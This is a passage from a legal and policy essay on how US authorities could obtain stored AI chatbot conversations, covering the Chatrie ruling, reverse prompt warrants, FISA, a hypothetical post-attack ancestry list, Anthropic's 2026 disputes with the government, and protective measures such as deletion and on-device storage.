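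The majority confined its holding to location data, but its reasoning fits chat logs well because people revisit, edit and delete old conversations much as they do documents. Conversations can also reveal more than location data. A phone's location may show that its owner visited a clinic, while a chat may contain the person's symptoms, diagnosis and fears. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, note that the opinion never mentions AI, but think it undercuts the argument that users surrender their privacy by typing into a company's system. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* similarly finds support in the opinion for protecting a broad range of stored personal data.

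The government could still argue that a chatbot user wants the company to have the prompt, because the company's own system reads and answers it, while an email provider carries a message to someone else. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a person who asks Google for directions also wants its computers to use his location. Company policies give the government a better argument, because a court could compare the human review and training they allow to the monitoring that the *Warshak* court warned about. The panel in Perkins Coie added that users might have weaker claims if they connect a chatbot to outside plug-ins or agents, because more companies can then see the data.

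Courts will probably require a warrant for the text of an ordinary conversation. The five justices in the majority have described stored documents and emails as private, and Gorsuch would look at the company's terms, which often let users export and delete their chats. Under his approach, a company's privacy promises could also help show that the data belongs to the user, even if the user could never win damages for a breach. The promises in the JetBlue case had no such use. As of early December 2026, though, no court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to chat logs.

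The rules for account records are less certain. The government can still get a user's name and payment details with a subpoena. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) suggests that, after *Chatrie*, a court order under the Act may no longer be enough for some sensitive records that the Act does not class as contents. Chatbots also produce data that is hard to classify, such as a stored memory that the user has diabetes or a safety score showing that a chat was flagged for violence. Both reveal something about what the user wrote, so a court could reasonably treat them as contents, but a company that disagreed might release them in response to a lesser order.

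A right to a warrant may also do little for a user once a search has happened. The district judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Stored Communications Act does not let a court exclude evidence merely because officers broke the Act, a gap that Pell and Salgado want Congress to close. The Act also does not require the government to tell the user when it uses a warrant, so the company may be the only one able to object beforehand.

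### When one phrase matches many users

Investigators use an ordinary warrant to gather evidence about a suspect, but they use a reverse prompt warrant to have a chatbot company identify who typed particular words. The OpenAI warrant was a reverse prompt warrant, but Pfefferkorn considers it properly limited because the agents already had good reason to suspect the person behind the account, and the text was long and distinctive enough to make a false match very unlikely. A shorter or more common phrase would make a false match more likely.

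Suppose a mayor receives an anonymous letter containing the words "your time in office is running out". Police believe the writer used a chatbot. They ask an AI company with 100 million users in the country for every account whose conversations contained that phrase in the past month. If the phrase appeared in the chats of one user in 100,000, the company would find 1,000 accounts.

| What the warrant asks for | Matching accounts | Chance that a given account is the writer's |
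|---|---|---|
| The phrase, anywhere in the country | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The phrase, only from the 500,000 users in the mayor's city | 5 | 1 in 5 |
| A whole paragraph of the letter, word for word | Probably 1 | High, unless someone pasted in a copy |

The other 999 people might include novelists, campaign volunteers and residents who had pasted in a news story about the threat. Some might never have typed the phrase, because the match could be in the chatbot's response, and chatbots tend to reuse stock wording. The chances in the table also assume that the writer used this company's chatbot. If he used another one, everyone who matched is innocent. If police asked for full histories as well as names, and each account held 200 conversations, they would receive 200,000 conversations in the hope of finding one.

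Lawyers disagree about what probable cause means for such a search. The government argued in *Chatrie* that it needed probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime. The warrant for the mayor's letter might be valid on that view, since the company may well hold the writer's chat. Chatrie compared the first step of the search to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. If police need grounds to suspect each person whose data they receive, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is far too low. The Supreme Court left this dispute to the appeals court too.

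Courts have already faced the same problem with search engines. After an arson in Colorado that killed several people, police asked Google to identify everyone who had searched for variations on the home's address in the previous two weeks. According to EFF, Google had to search the queries of a billion users. Colorado's highest court allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In a later Colorado case, Courthouse News reported, a judge threw out a warrant for Google searches of a Fort Collins address because it demanded too many records and placed an undue burden on the company.

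Some requests single out people with political interests. In a 2023 warrant, the Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one as "grossly overbroad". The public learned of the dispute only when a court unsealed the records in June 2026.

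A reverse prompt warrant could also produce a list of people in a particular group. If agents sought the identity of everyone who had asked a chatbot what happens after a visa expires, they would get a rough list of people who might be in the country unlawfully, along with immigration lawyers, students and worried relatives. The Treasury got its list of Japanese Americans in 1943 without showing a judge any reason to suspect them. Agents today would have to convince a judge they had probable cause, but a question about visas is poor evidence of a crime.

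A judge might still approve too broad a search, and much would then depend on whether the company objected. In Chatrie's case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a search for a common phrase could not do. The policy gives OpenAI a reason to object, but if a court rejects the objection, the company has to obey the warrant.

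## How a national emergency could reach stored AI conversations

Police investigating a crime usually start with a suspect or a piece of evidence. In an emergency, officials may instead want to know about everyone in a group, as the Treasury did when it asked for the Washington list in 1943.

In a hypothetical case, attackers bomb a railway station in an American city, and a group abroad claims responsibility. A federal agency asks an AI company for the name and address of every user in the city whose chats suggest a particular ancestry. The company has 400,000 users there, and 8,000 of them have that ancestry.

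The 1940 census recorded each person's race, so clerks could copy it from the form. The AI company would have to infer ancestry from clues such as the languages people use, the relatives they mention and the holidays they celebrate. It could use its own language model to search every chat for these clues. Suppose the model finds 90% of the 8,000 people and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It would list 7,200 people with the ancestry and 11,760 without it, so about 62% of the 18,960 names would be mistakes. The other 38% would be listed only because of their ancestry, which is no evidence that they helped the attackers.

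The table sets out the ways officials might try to get the list or the chats behind it, starting with the one that needs the least new law.

| Route | Who decides | What it reaches | Whether users learn of it | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary emergency disclosure | The company | Chats and account records relating to a danger of death or serious injury | The law does not require notice | The company's good faith, if a user finds out and sues |
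| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Name, address, length of service and billing records for an identified person or account, but no chats | Not while the FBI's gag lasts | The demand and the gag, if the company objects |
| Individual foreign-intelligence order | A judge of the secret FISA court | Chats and records of a suspected agent of a foreign power | Usually only if the government uses the evidence against them | Probable cause, with only the government present |
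| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under procedures the FISA court approves | Communications of foreigners abroad | Usually only if the government uses the evidence against them | The general procedures, and any challenge by a company |
| New emergency law | Whoever Congress names | Whatever Congress includes | Only if Congress requires notice | Whether the law is constitutional, if someone can bring a case |

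### Asking the company to volunteer

The Stored Communications Act bans providers from disclosing conversations but makes an exception for emergencies. Under section 2702, as FindLaw reproduces it, a provider may give the government a conversation if it believes "in good faith" that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". A matching exception covers account records. An agency that persuades the company to disclose under either exception does not need a warrant or a subpoena.

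This rule makes sense in a real emergency. If a user told a chatbot where a second bomb was hidden, almost everyone would want the company to call the police immediately.

The ancestry list fits the exception poorly, because the company may disclose only communications "relating to the emergency". A chat about a grandmother's recipes does not relate to a bombing just because she came from the bombers' country. A careful lawyer would refuse the request. But the exception depends on what the company believes, and in the first days after an attack the company would know little beyond what officials told it.

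Congress created this exception in the PATRIOT Act in 2001 and loosened it in 2002. A provider originally needed a reasonable belief in an immediate danger, but now needs only a good-faith belief in a danger. Officials have also exaggerated emergencies. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent telephone companies more than 700 letters that cited urgent circumstances and asked for call records. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that many did not involve an emergency.

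The Act does not require anyone to tell the users. The Attorney General must report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures, but the report counts only accounts whose data went to the Justice Department, so it would omit the ancestry list if Homeland Security or the Army received it. Roosevelt's 1942 rules had a similar gap for requests for names.

A user who did find out could sue the company and ask a court to examine whether the company had acted in good faith. The user could also argue that the company had acted as the government's agent, which would make the disclosure a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government would probably rely on the exception for urgent searches, but it would have to explain what was urgent about that particular user's chats.

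The Act also lets a provider give account records, though not the contents of conversations, to "any person other than a governmental entity". A contractor or data broker could therefore receive records that the company could not give directly to an agency, much as Torch Concepts received JetBlue's. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) describes government purchases of commercial data as a way around constitutional and statutory limits. The ancestry list would be harder to pass along this way, because a court could well decide that a label inferred from someone's conversations reveals the contents of those conversations.

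### National security letters

If the company refused, the FBI could use a national security letter, a written demand that no judge has to approve, to compel it to provide some records. The head of an FBI field office can sign one. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* requires the official to certify that the information is relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI cannot investigate an American solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship.

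A national security letter could not lawfully demand the ancestry list. The FBI has to use "a term that specifically identifies a person, entity, telephone number, or account", and an ancestry is not such a term. In 2015, Congress also banned using these letters to collect communications records in bulk, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* explains. The company could also argue that the statute covers only records "in its custody or possession", which would exclude a list it has never compiled.

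The letters would be more useful once officials had a list of people from another source. Suppose the FBI obtained 6,000 email addresses from a community association's membership roll. It could then demand the names and home addresses behind any matching AI accounts, provided an official certified that the information was relevant. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shows that the FBI issued roughly 9,000 to 11,000 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, averaging about three requests each. At that rate, 6,000 accounts would take about 2,000 letters, or about a fifth of a year's total. The FBI could use fewer, because the statute does not limit the number of requests in a letter.

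The FBI can forbid an AI company to reveal a national security letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company can challenge both the letter and the gag in court. The user has no practical way to challenge them because the user does not know about either.

### Foreign-intelligence orders

An intelligence agency would generally need an individual order under FISA to read the conversations of someone in the city. A judge of the secret court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A person's ancestry does not establish either, and these orders do not permit bulk collection. In an urgent case, the Attorney General can approve surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days and meet the same standard.

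For 15 days after Congress declares war, FISA lets the President authorise surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence without a court order, whatever other laws provide. Congress has not declared war since 1942. Its 2001 resolution authorised the use of force but did not declare war, so this provision would probably not apply to an attack like the one in the hypothetical.

The FISA power over business records has shrunk. In most new investigations it reaches only airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle-rental firms. The broader PATRIOT Act version, which covers "any tangible thing", still applies to investigations that began before 15 March 2020 or concern offences from before then. It also forbids bulk collection, but ODNI estimates that in 2025 three orders against three targets produced 268,369 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.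 The total includes those of everyone who had been in contact with the targets.

Section 702, by contrast, lets the government collect communications without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit general procedures to the FISA court, which can approve them for up to a year. The two officials can then direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad. The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025.

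Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court approvals and directives to companies in force until they run out. The FISA court gave its latest approval on 17 March 2026, so the government can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The companies also keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008, when it refused to obey a directive after an earlier law had lapsed. The FISA court ordered it to comply.

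As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms, and have long sought to require a warrant before data collected under it can be searched for Americans' information.

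In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill any gap in surveillance. Such an order could not repeal the parts of FISA that remain in force, so it would have the same weakness as the order J.C. Capt proposed in December 1941.

Officials could not lawfully use Section 702 to produce the ancestry list, because they cannot use it to target anyone in the United States, citizen or not. They can use it to collect emails that Americans send to foreign targets. Collecting a target's chatbot conversations would pick up Americans' words less often, because a chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant. An American's words might still turn up if the target pasted them into a chat or connected an inbox to the chatbot.

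Users abroad are more exposed, because an AI company that received a directive could have to hand over the chats of a foreigner overseas without a judge having considered that person individually. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, notes that the warrant reformers want would protect only Americans. The directives are secret, so the public cannot tell which AI companies, if any, have received one.

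After an attack, the FBI could also search the Section 702 data it already held for people in the city. It made 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022. Since 2024 the law has required a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, but not a judge. One search for each of the 18,960 people on the hypothetical list would be more than twice the 2025 total but less than a sixth of the 2022 total. The FBI clearly has the capacity to run that many searches, but it is much more doubtful that it could justify each one under the current rules.

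The government must notify people before it uses FISA evidence against them in court. In 2025 it gave such notice in only six criminal proceedings, none of which involved Section 702. Someone whom officials watched, questioned or put on a list, but did not take to court, would probably never find out about the surveillance.

### A new law

None of these powers would clearly produce the ancestry list, so an agency determined to get it would want a new law. Congress could take most of the wording from earlier statutes. The law could require AI companies, notwithstanding any other provision of law, to give the Secretary of Homeland Security any information the Secretary needs in connection with the emergency. Congress could also cover information that companies hold "now or hereafter", as it did for the census in 1942, and bar lawsuits against companies that comply, as it did for the telephone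 companies in 2008.

Such a law would override the Stored Communications Act, state privacy laws and every promise in a company's terms of service. A company could no longer refuse, as Qwest reportedly did when the NSA asked for call records, and the immunity would give it much less reason to resist. Congress could also require companies to keep chats they would otherwise delete, or to search for ancestry themselves, either of which would give the agency information it could not easily get from existing records.

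Congress could not override the Constitution. Users would argue that the demand was an unreasonable search, and *Chatrie* would help them show that it counted as a search. They could also argue that it denied them equal protection. Courts allow the government to single people out by ancestry only if it has a compelling reason and goes no further than necessary. A list of 18,960 people, with no evidence against any of them, would be very hard to defend under that test.

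But someone would have to bring the case. The company might prefer to keep its immunity rather than sue, and if the law kept the demand secret, users would have trouble proving that the agency had their data. AT&T's customers tried for years to prove the same thing and never succeeded.

A new law would also take time. Congress took less than four months after Pearl Harbor to lift census confidentiality and 45 days after the September 11 attacks to pass the PATRIOT Act. An agency that wanted names within a week would have to start by asking the company for them.

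### What the 2010 census opinion leaves out

In 2010, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the PATRIOT Act did not give investigators access to census answers. This offers AI users little reassurance, because the opinion upheld a specific ban on disclosing those answers. The ban had no exception for investigators, so officials who wanted the answers had to argue that a later law had overridden it.

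The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure begins "Except as provided", and the exceptions include emergencies as well as the warrants, court orders and subpoenas that the Act authorises. An official who wants someone's chats can use one of these exceptions without claiming that Congress has repealed anything, so the presumption in favour of confidentiality does not apply.

AI conversations also lack the long record of protective interpretation that the office relied on for the census.

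The opinion would be more useful if Congress passed a vague emergency law that told companies to give the government all necessary help. A company could then argue that Congress had not clearly cancelled the warrant requirement. The company might have to persuade a court, because the Justice Department did not apply that presumption when it defended the NSA's surveillance. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the override clause from Section 1402.

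### Pressure on the companies

An emergency disclosure is legally voluntary, but a company may feel it has little choice if the government can damage its business. Two disputes involving Anthropic in 2026 show how much damage the government can do.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the military had integrated Claude into its classified systems under terms that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use". Its chief technology officer said law and department policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Scott cites a *New York Times* report that officials specifically wanted to collect and analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web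 browsing.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a directive to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The restrictions covered the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

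OpenAI has said that its agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance. Just Security objects that the government does not count buying data from brokers, or picking up Americans' communications through foreign-intelligence programmes, as mass domestic surveillance. If officials read the agreement that way, the ban would leave out much of what worries critics.

Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because officials had relied on two separate laws. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supported Anthropic with a brief on the breadth of the department's data collection and the dangers of AI surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

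A month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found enough grounds for the department's view that relying on Claude was a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

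Supporters of the Pentagon think Anthropic asked for too much. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". That is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one to restrict what contractors may use, although the department has an interest in the tools they use for its work.

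The second dispute came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which also runs the Census Bureau, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the action as part of what has in practice become a licensing system.

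The government was therefore able to use existing laws to cut an AI company off from military work and take its best products off the market. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model on data from other sources, and the Commerce Department acted against the models themselves, so neither dispute was about users' conversations. No public evidence shows that officials in either dispute asked Anthropic for users' chats. We also cannot infer from Anthropic's refusal whether it would resist a request for user data after an attack, when its own policy would let it disclose data to prevent serious harm.

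In the hypothetical case, the pressure would matter most when the agency asked the company to hand over the list voluntarily. An official would not have to threaten the company if it was waiting for a contract or an export decision from the same government. JetBlue had much less at stake when it agreed to the TSA's request in 2002.

Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. That gives other companies a commercial reason to resist, but only if the public hears about the dispute. A company would gain no new customers by refusing a request that stayed secret, and it might not lose any by agreeing.

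### How far the census comparison holds

AI users have some important advantages over the people who answered the 1940 census. Answering was compulsory, while people can choose not to use a chatbot, leave out their names or delete a conversation. The government also already held the census answers, so in 1943 two departments could arrange their disclosure by letter. Officials who want chats must go to a company, which can refuse or sue. Google fought the pipe-bomb warrant, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon within two weeks of Hegseth's directive.

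But a company's lawsuit protects users only when the company's interests match theirs. Anthropic sued over its own treatment, and a company that depended on the government might settle such a dispute by giving up something that mattered more to its users than to itself. Because people are free to avoid chatbots, the government can also argue that users chose to share their information, although a similar argument about phone locations failed in *Chatrie*.

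In other ways the census comparison understates the danger. The 1940 census asked a fixed set of questions once, and its addresses were more than three years old when the Secret Service received them. A chatbot company that receives a similar request may hold a conversation from that morning about a user's illness, religious doubt or anger at the government.

In 1943, officials could easily pick out only the groups that the census had recorded. With a language model, officials today could search for almost any group they could describe, including people who seemed sympathetic to the attackers' cause. Scott warns that AI can already infer a person's religion, associations and political leanings from commercial data, and conversations would usually give it much more information. The search would also need fewer people. A few engineers could run a model over 400,000 accounts, whereas clerks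 had to read handwritten schedules to find the 79 names in Washington, and any clerk might have objected or remembered the search later.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If an enumerator recorded someone's race wrongly, anyone could have checked the entry against the person. A model might wrongly flag someone because of a hundred small clues, all of them accurate, and neither the user nor the agency might be able to tell which ones caused the error.

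The companies' dependence on government business is harder to compare. The administration could force William Lane Austin to retire because the Census Bureau was part of the government, whereas officials cannot dismiss the head of an AI company. But Austin had no investors or $200 million contract to consider, and a statute required him to refuse.

### Whether 1942 is a poor guide

The events of 1942 and 1943 may be a poor guide to the next emergency, because the Supreme Court and Congress have both changed their positions since then. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had disobeyed an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". In 1971 Congress barred the government from detaining citizens without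 an act of Congress, and in 1988 it apologised for the internment and paid each survivor $20,000.

Courts have recently intervened while events were still under way. Judges halted the transfer of tax addresses to immigration authorities within months, and Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon on a question of national security. Civil-liberties groups and reporters also watch government surveillance far more closely than anyone watched the Census Bureau in 1943. Common Dreams cites a poll in which 76% of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens. The question didn't cover stored chats, but people who oppose forced access to the technology would probably oppose forced access to chats too.

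These changes make an open repetition of 1942 much less likely. An agency that publicly demanded a list of everyone of a certain ancestry would face lawsuits within days and would probably lose.

They offer less protection against a demand that is secret or less blunt. The opinion in which Roberts rejected *Korematsu* also accepted the government's security reasons for President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and upheld them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority "merely replaces one 'gravely wrong' decision with another". The comparison is disputable because the restrictions applied to foreigners seeking to enter the country, not to residents. Still, the decision shows that the Court can condemn *Korematsu* and still defer to a president on security.

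An agency could also avoid mentioning ancestry by asking for users who wrote in a certain language, sent money to a certain country and had recently planned a trip there. The list would include many of the same people as a request that named their ancestry. But to win an equal-protection case, they would generally have to prove that officials meant to single them out for their ancestry, which is difficult without the agency's internal papers.

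Courts also cannot review a disclosure they do not know about, and national security letters and FISA orders are normally secret. Even in the tax case, where the agreement was public, ICE received the addresses before any judge stopped the sharing.

The poll is an even weaker guide, because people answered it when there had been no recent attack. Opinion can change quickly after an attack, as it did in early 1942.

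## Which limits would hold in an emergency

Within four months of Pearl Harbor, Congress lifted the limit on how census answers could be used, including answers people had already given. The strength of any safeguard on AI conversations therefore depends partly on who can remove it, how fast, and whether removing it exposes what a company has already stored.

| Safeguard | Who can remove it | How fast | Whether removal exposes stored chats |
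|---|---|---|---|
| Law against disclosure and compelled production | Congress | Weeks or months | Yes, unless Congress opens only new chats |
| Rule that later laws must name the data | Congress | In the same bill that opens the data | Yes |
| Contract with fixed damages | The company, for future chats; Congress, for any | On notice, or weeks or months | Yes |
| Criminal penalties for officials | Congress, or the President by pardon | A pardon can be immediate | Yes |
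| Deletion after 30 days | The company, or a court that orders it to preserve data | A day | Only those from the last 30 days |
| Zero data retention | The company or a court | Days | Only what the exceptions let the company keep |
| Storage and processing on the user's device | The company, through a software update | Days or weeks | Only what is on the device |
| Sealed hardware that keeps no copy | The company, by changing its software | Days or weeks | No |

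### A census-style law for chats

Title 13 bars the Census Bureau from disclosing people's answers and also protects those answers from courts and other agencies. A similar law for AI chats would have to stop companies from volunteering them and agencies from demanding them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) comes fairly close. It would bar government entities from compelling a chatbot provider to produce chat logs without a warrant under section 2518, part of the federal wiretap law. To issue that warrant, a judge must find probable cause and also find that ordinary investigation has failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. This test is stricter than the one police must meet for stored email.

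The bill's wording would also seem to rule out using FISA orders and Section 702 directives to get chats, since neither is a section 2518 warrant. But because the bill does not mention FISA, government lawyers could use the clear-statement argument against users, arguing that Congress would not have barred foreign-intelligence collection without saying so.

Voluntary disclosure is a bigger gap, because an agency in a hurry would try that first. The bill does not expressly ban it, but it forbids companies to sell chat logs and defines selling to include "making available such data" to a third party. A user could argue that this covers giving logs to an agency for free, though a court might find that a strained reading of "sell".

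The bill would also let users have their chats deleted on request and would cap storage at five years, which is no shorter than Anthropic's present limit for training data. It would bar companies from telling users that their chats are confidential, which would at least stop them from making a promise that a court order or a later law could override.

Representative Valerie Foushee introduced the bill on 9 July 2026, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. WTFVote's *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

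The states are more active. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year, and EPIC reports that New Jersey is advancing one based on the same model as Foushee's bill. A state law could restrain companies and the state's own police, but a valid federal demand would override it.

### Making Congress name the data

Congress could add a clause saying that no later law opens chat logs unless it expressly mentions them. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 has a similar clause, which applies the Act to later federal laws unless they explicitly exclude it. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that such a clause cannot bind a later Congress, although courts may still use it to interpret an unclear law.

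The clause would give chats something like the presumption that protected census answers from the PATRIOT Act. In its 2010 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel relied mainly on the long history of census confidentiality, but it also cited two of its earlier opinions about other records. In 1988 it had refused to read a general disclosure law as covering trade secrets held by the Food and Drug Administration. In 1980 it had protected companies' vehicle safety reports in the same way, reasoning that companies would report less fully if they expected regulators to share the information. A law written specifically for chats might therefore receive a similar presumption without sixty years of history.

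This would protect well against vague laws and inventive lawyers, but only weakly against a determined Congress. Section 1402 named the Commerce Department's records, so it would have passed the test easily. The clause would at least force an emergency bill to mention chatbots explicitly, where reporters and members of Congress could find the provision. Congress passed the census clause even though the *New York Times* had found it in February 1942.

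### Fixed damages and prison terms

JetBlue's passengers lost their contract claim because they could not show an economic loss. A company could avoid that problem by promising each user a fixed sum, perhaps $1,000, for any disclosure that the law did not require. If it volunteered the list of 18,960 people in the hypothetical station bombing, it would owe them $18.96 million. Courts generally enforce such terms when the loss is hard to measure and the sum is a reasonable estimate of it, but not when the sum is a punishment.

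The promise would make a company's lawyers more cautious about helping an agency voluntarily. It would have no effect on a compulsory demand, because federal law shields providers that comply with legal process, and ZwillGen expects that immunity to survive *Chatrie*. Congress could also cancel any claims against the company afterward, as it did for the telephone companies in 2008. The Constitution's ban on impairing contracts applies to states but not to Congress.

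Foushee's bill would let users claim their actual loss or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could award up to five times as much for a knowing violation. At $10,000 each, the people on the list could claim $189.6 million in total. But only "a person injured" could sue, so a judge might again ask what the user had lost.

Criminal penalties can apply to officials as well as companies, but their effect depends on what they punish. Under Section 1402, officials faced two years in prison only if they departed from the approved procedure. A more useful offence would cover officials who ask for data they are not entitled to. Congress created a similar offence in tax law in 1998, when it made it a crime for the President, the Vice President and their staffs to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

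An official who expects the current Attorney General to protect them might still worry about the next one, since prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge. A pardon would remove that worry, and so would keeping the offense secret for as long as the Washington list was kept secret.

### Sam Altman's proposed privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a different legal protection, a privilege for conversations with AI like those for conversations with doctors and lawyers. According to Business Insider, he told *The Atlantic* that "maybe there should be" one. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that he has made the case repeatedly. Such a privilege would let users keep some conversations out of evidence even when they were relevant to a case.

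The broad privilege Altman appears to want remains a proposal, and Ifrah Law thinks it is unlikely any time soon, mainly because federal courts are reluctant to create new privileges. Some users already have narrower protection. Although Judge Rakoff refused to protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with a chatbot, courts in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* protected AI-assisted work by people representing themselves. Those rulings rest on an older rule about preparing for litigation and don't cover ordinary chats.

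The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* collects the objections to a legal privilege for AI chats. A doctor or lawyer owes professional duties that a chatbot company does not. People might also run damaging documents through a chatbot just to hide them from a court. And it is hard to justify keeping chats from a judge while the company can still study them for training or advertising. OpenAI also has an interest in such a privilege, since it could have helped the company resist the demand for 20 million chats in the *New York Times* case.

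Even a broad privilege would probably do little in an emergency. Privileges mainly control what courts can compel and use as evidence, and an agency compiling a list of people to watch may never go to court. Lawmakers would also almost certainly make an exception for imminent threats, and officials would use it after an attack.

### Chats that no longer exist

If a new law opens a company's files, it still cannot recover conversations the company has completely erased. Complete erasure includes the chat history on the screen, backups, saved memories, and copies set aside for training or safety checks. A company can make the backups unreadable by encrypting each user's chats with a separate key and then destroying the key.

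The main weakness is that someone can stop the deletion, as Magistrate Judge Wang did with a single order in May 2025. Suppose a user has one conversation a day, and a court orders the company to stop deleting. Ninety days later, a company with a 30-day limit would hold 120 of that user's chats, while a company with a five-year limit would hold about 1,915. The shorter limit would not protect anything the user wrote after the order, but most of the earlier chats would already have been deleted.

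Zero data retention is a stronger limit because it leaves almost nothing to collect from before an order, though the order could still make the company start recording. Axios noted that OpenAI's consumer users cannot get this protection even if they pay.

Business customers cannot entirely rely on zero data retention. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days' storage as the default for the models it covers, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has temporarily restored zero retention for eligible customers, but it "may modify or withdraw the arrangement".

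Under the system meant to replace it, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI's planned system also lets customers control the data, but it reports the type of activity detected to OpenAI.

These designs keep employees from reading the chats, which is a real improvement. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published when the companies announced their plans, points out that the companies' own software still has to unlock and read the data. At that time, neither company had published an independent audit or explained whether a court could obtain a customer's logs through a lawsuit against the AI company.

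The scanning software could be used to compile a list. The agency in the station bombing case might not have needed to read any chats. If a law required the company's software to look for signs of ancestry instead of cyberattacks, a label beside each account would be enough. With Anthropic's design, the law would also have to redirect the warnings, which now go to the customer.

### How Google moved its location data

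Google is the best test so far of whether a company can avoid a government demand by redesigning its systems. It used to store the Location History of more than 500 million users centrally. According to Pfefferkorn, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received.

At first, Google fought the broadest warrants one at a time. In its Supreme Court brief in *Chatrie*, Google (2026) said it had raised more than 3,000 constitutional objections since 2022, and that police never replied to over 2,500 of them. One warrant that Google successfully challenged covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. By drawing an area on a map, investigators would have obtained something close to a list of people by religion without asking for one.

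In December 2023 Google announced that it would store the data on users' own phones. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all of that data from its servers, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. Google took 19 months to make the change, but finished almost a year before the Court decided *Chatrie*.

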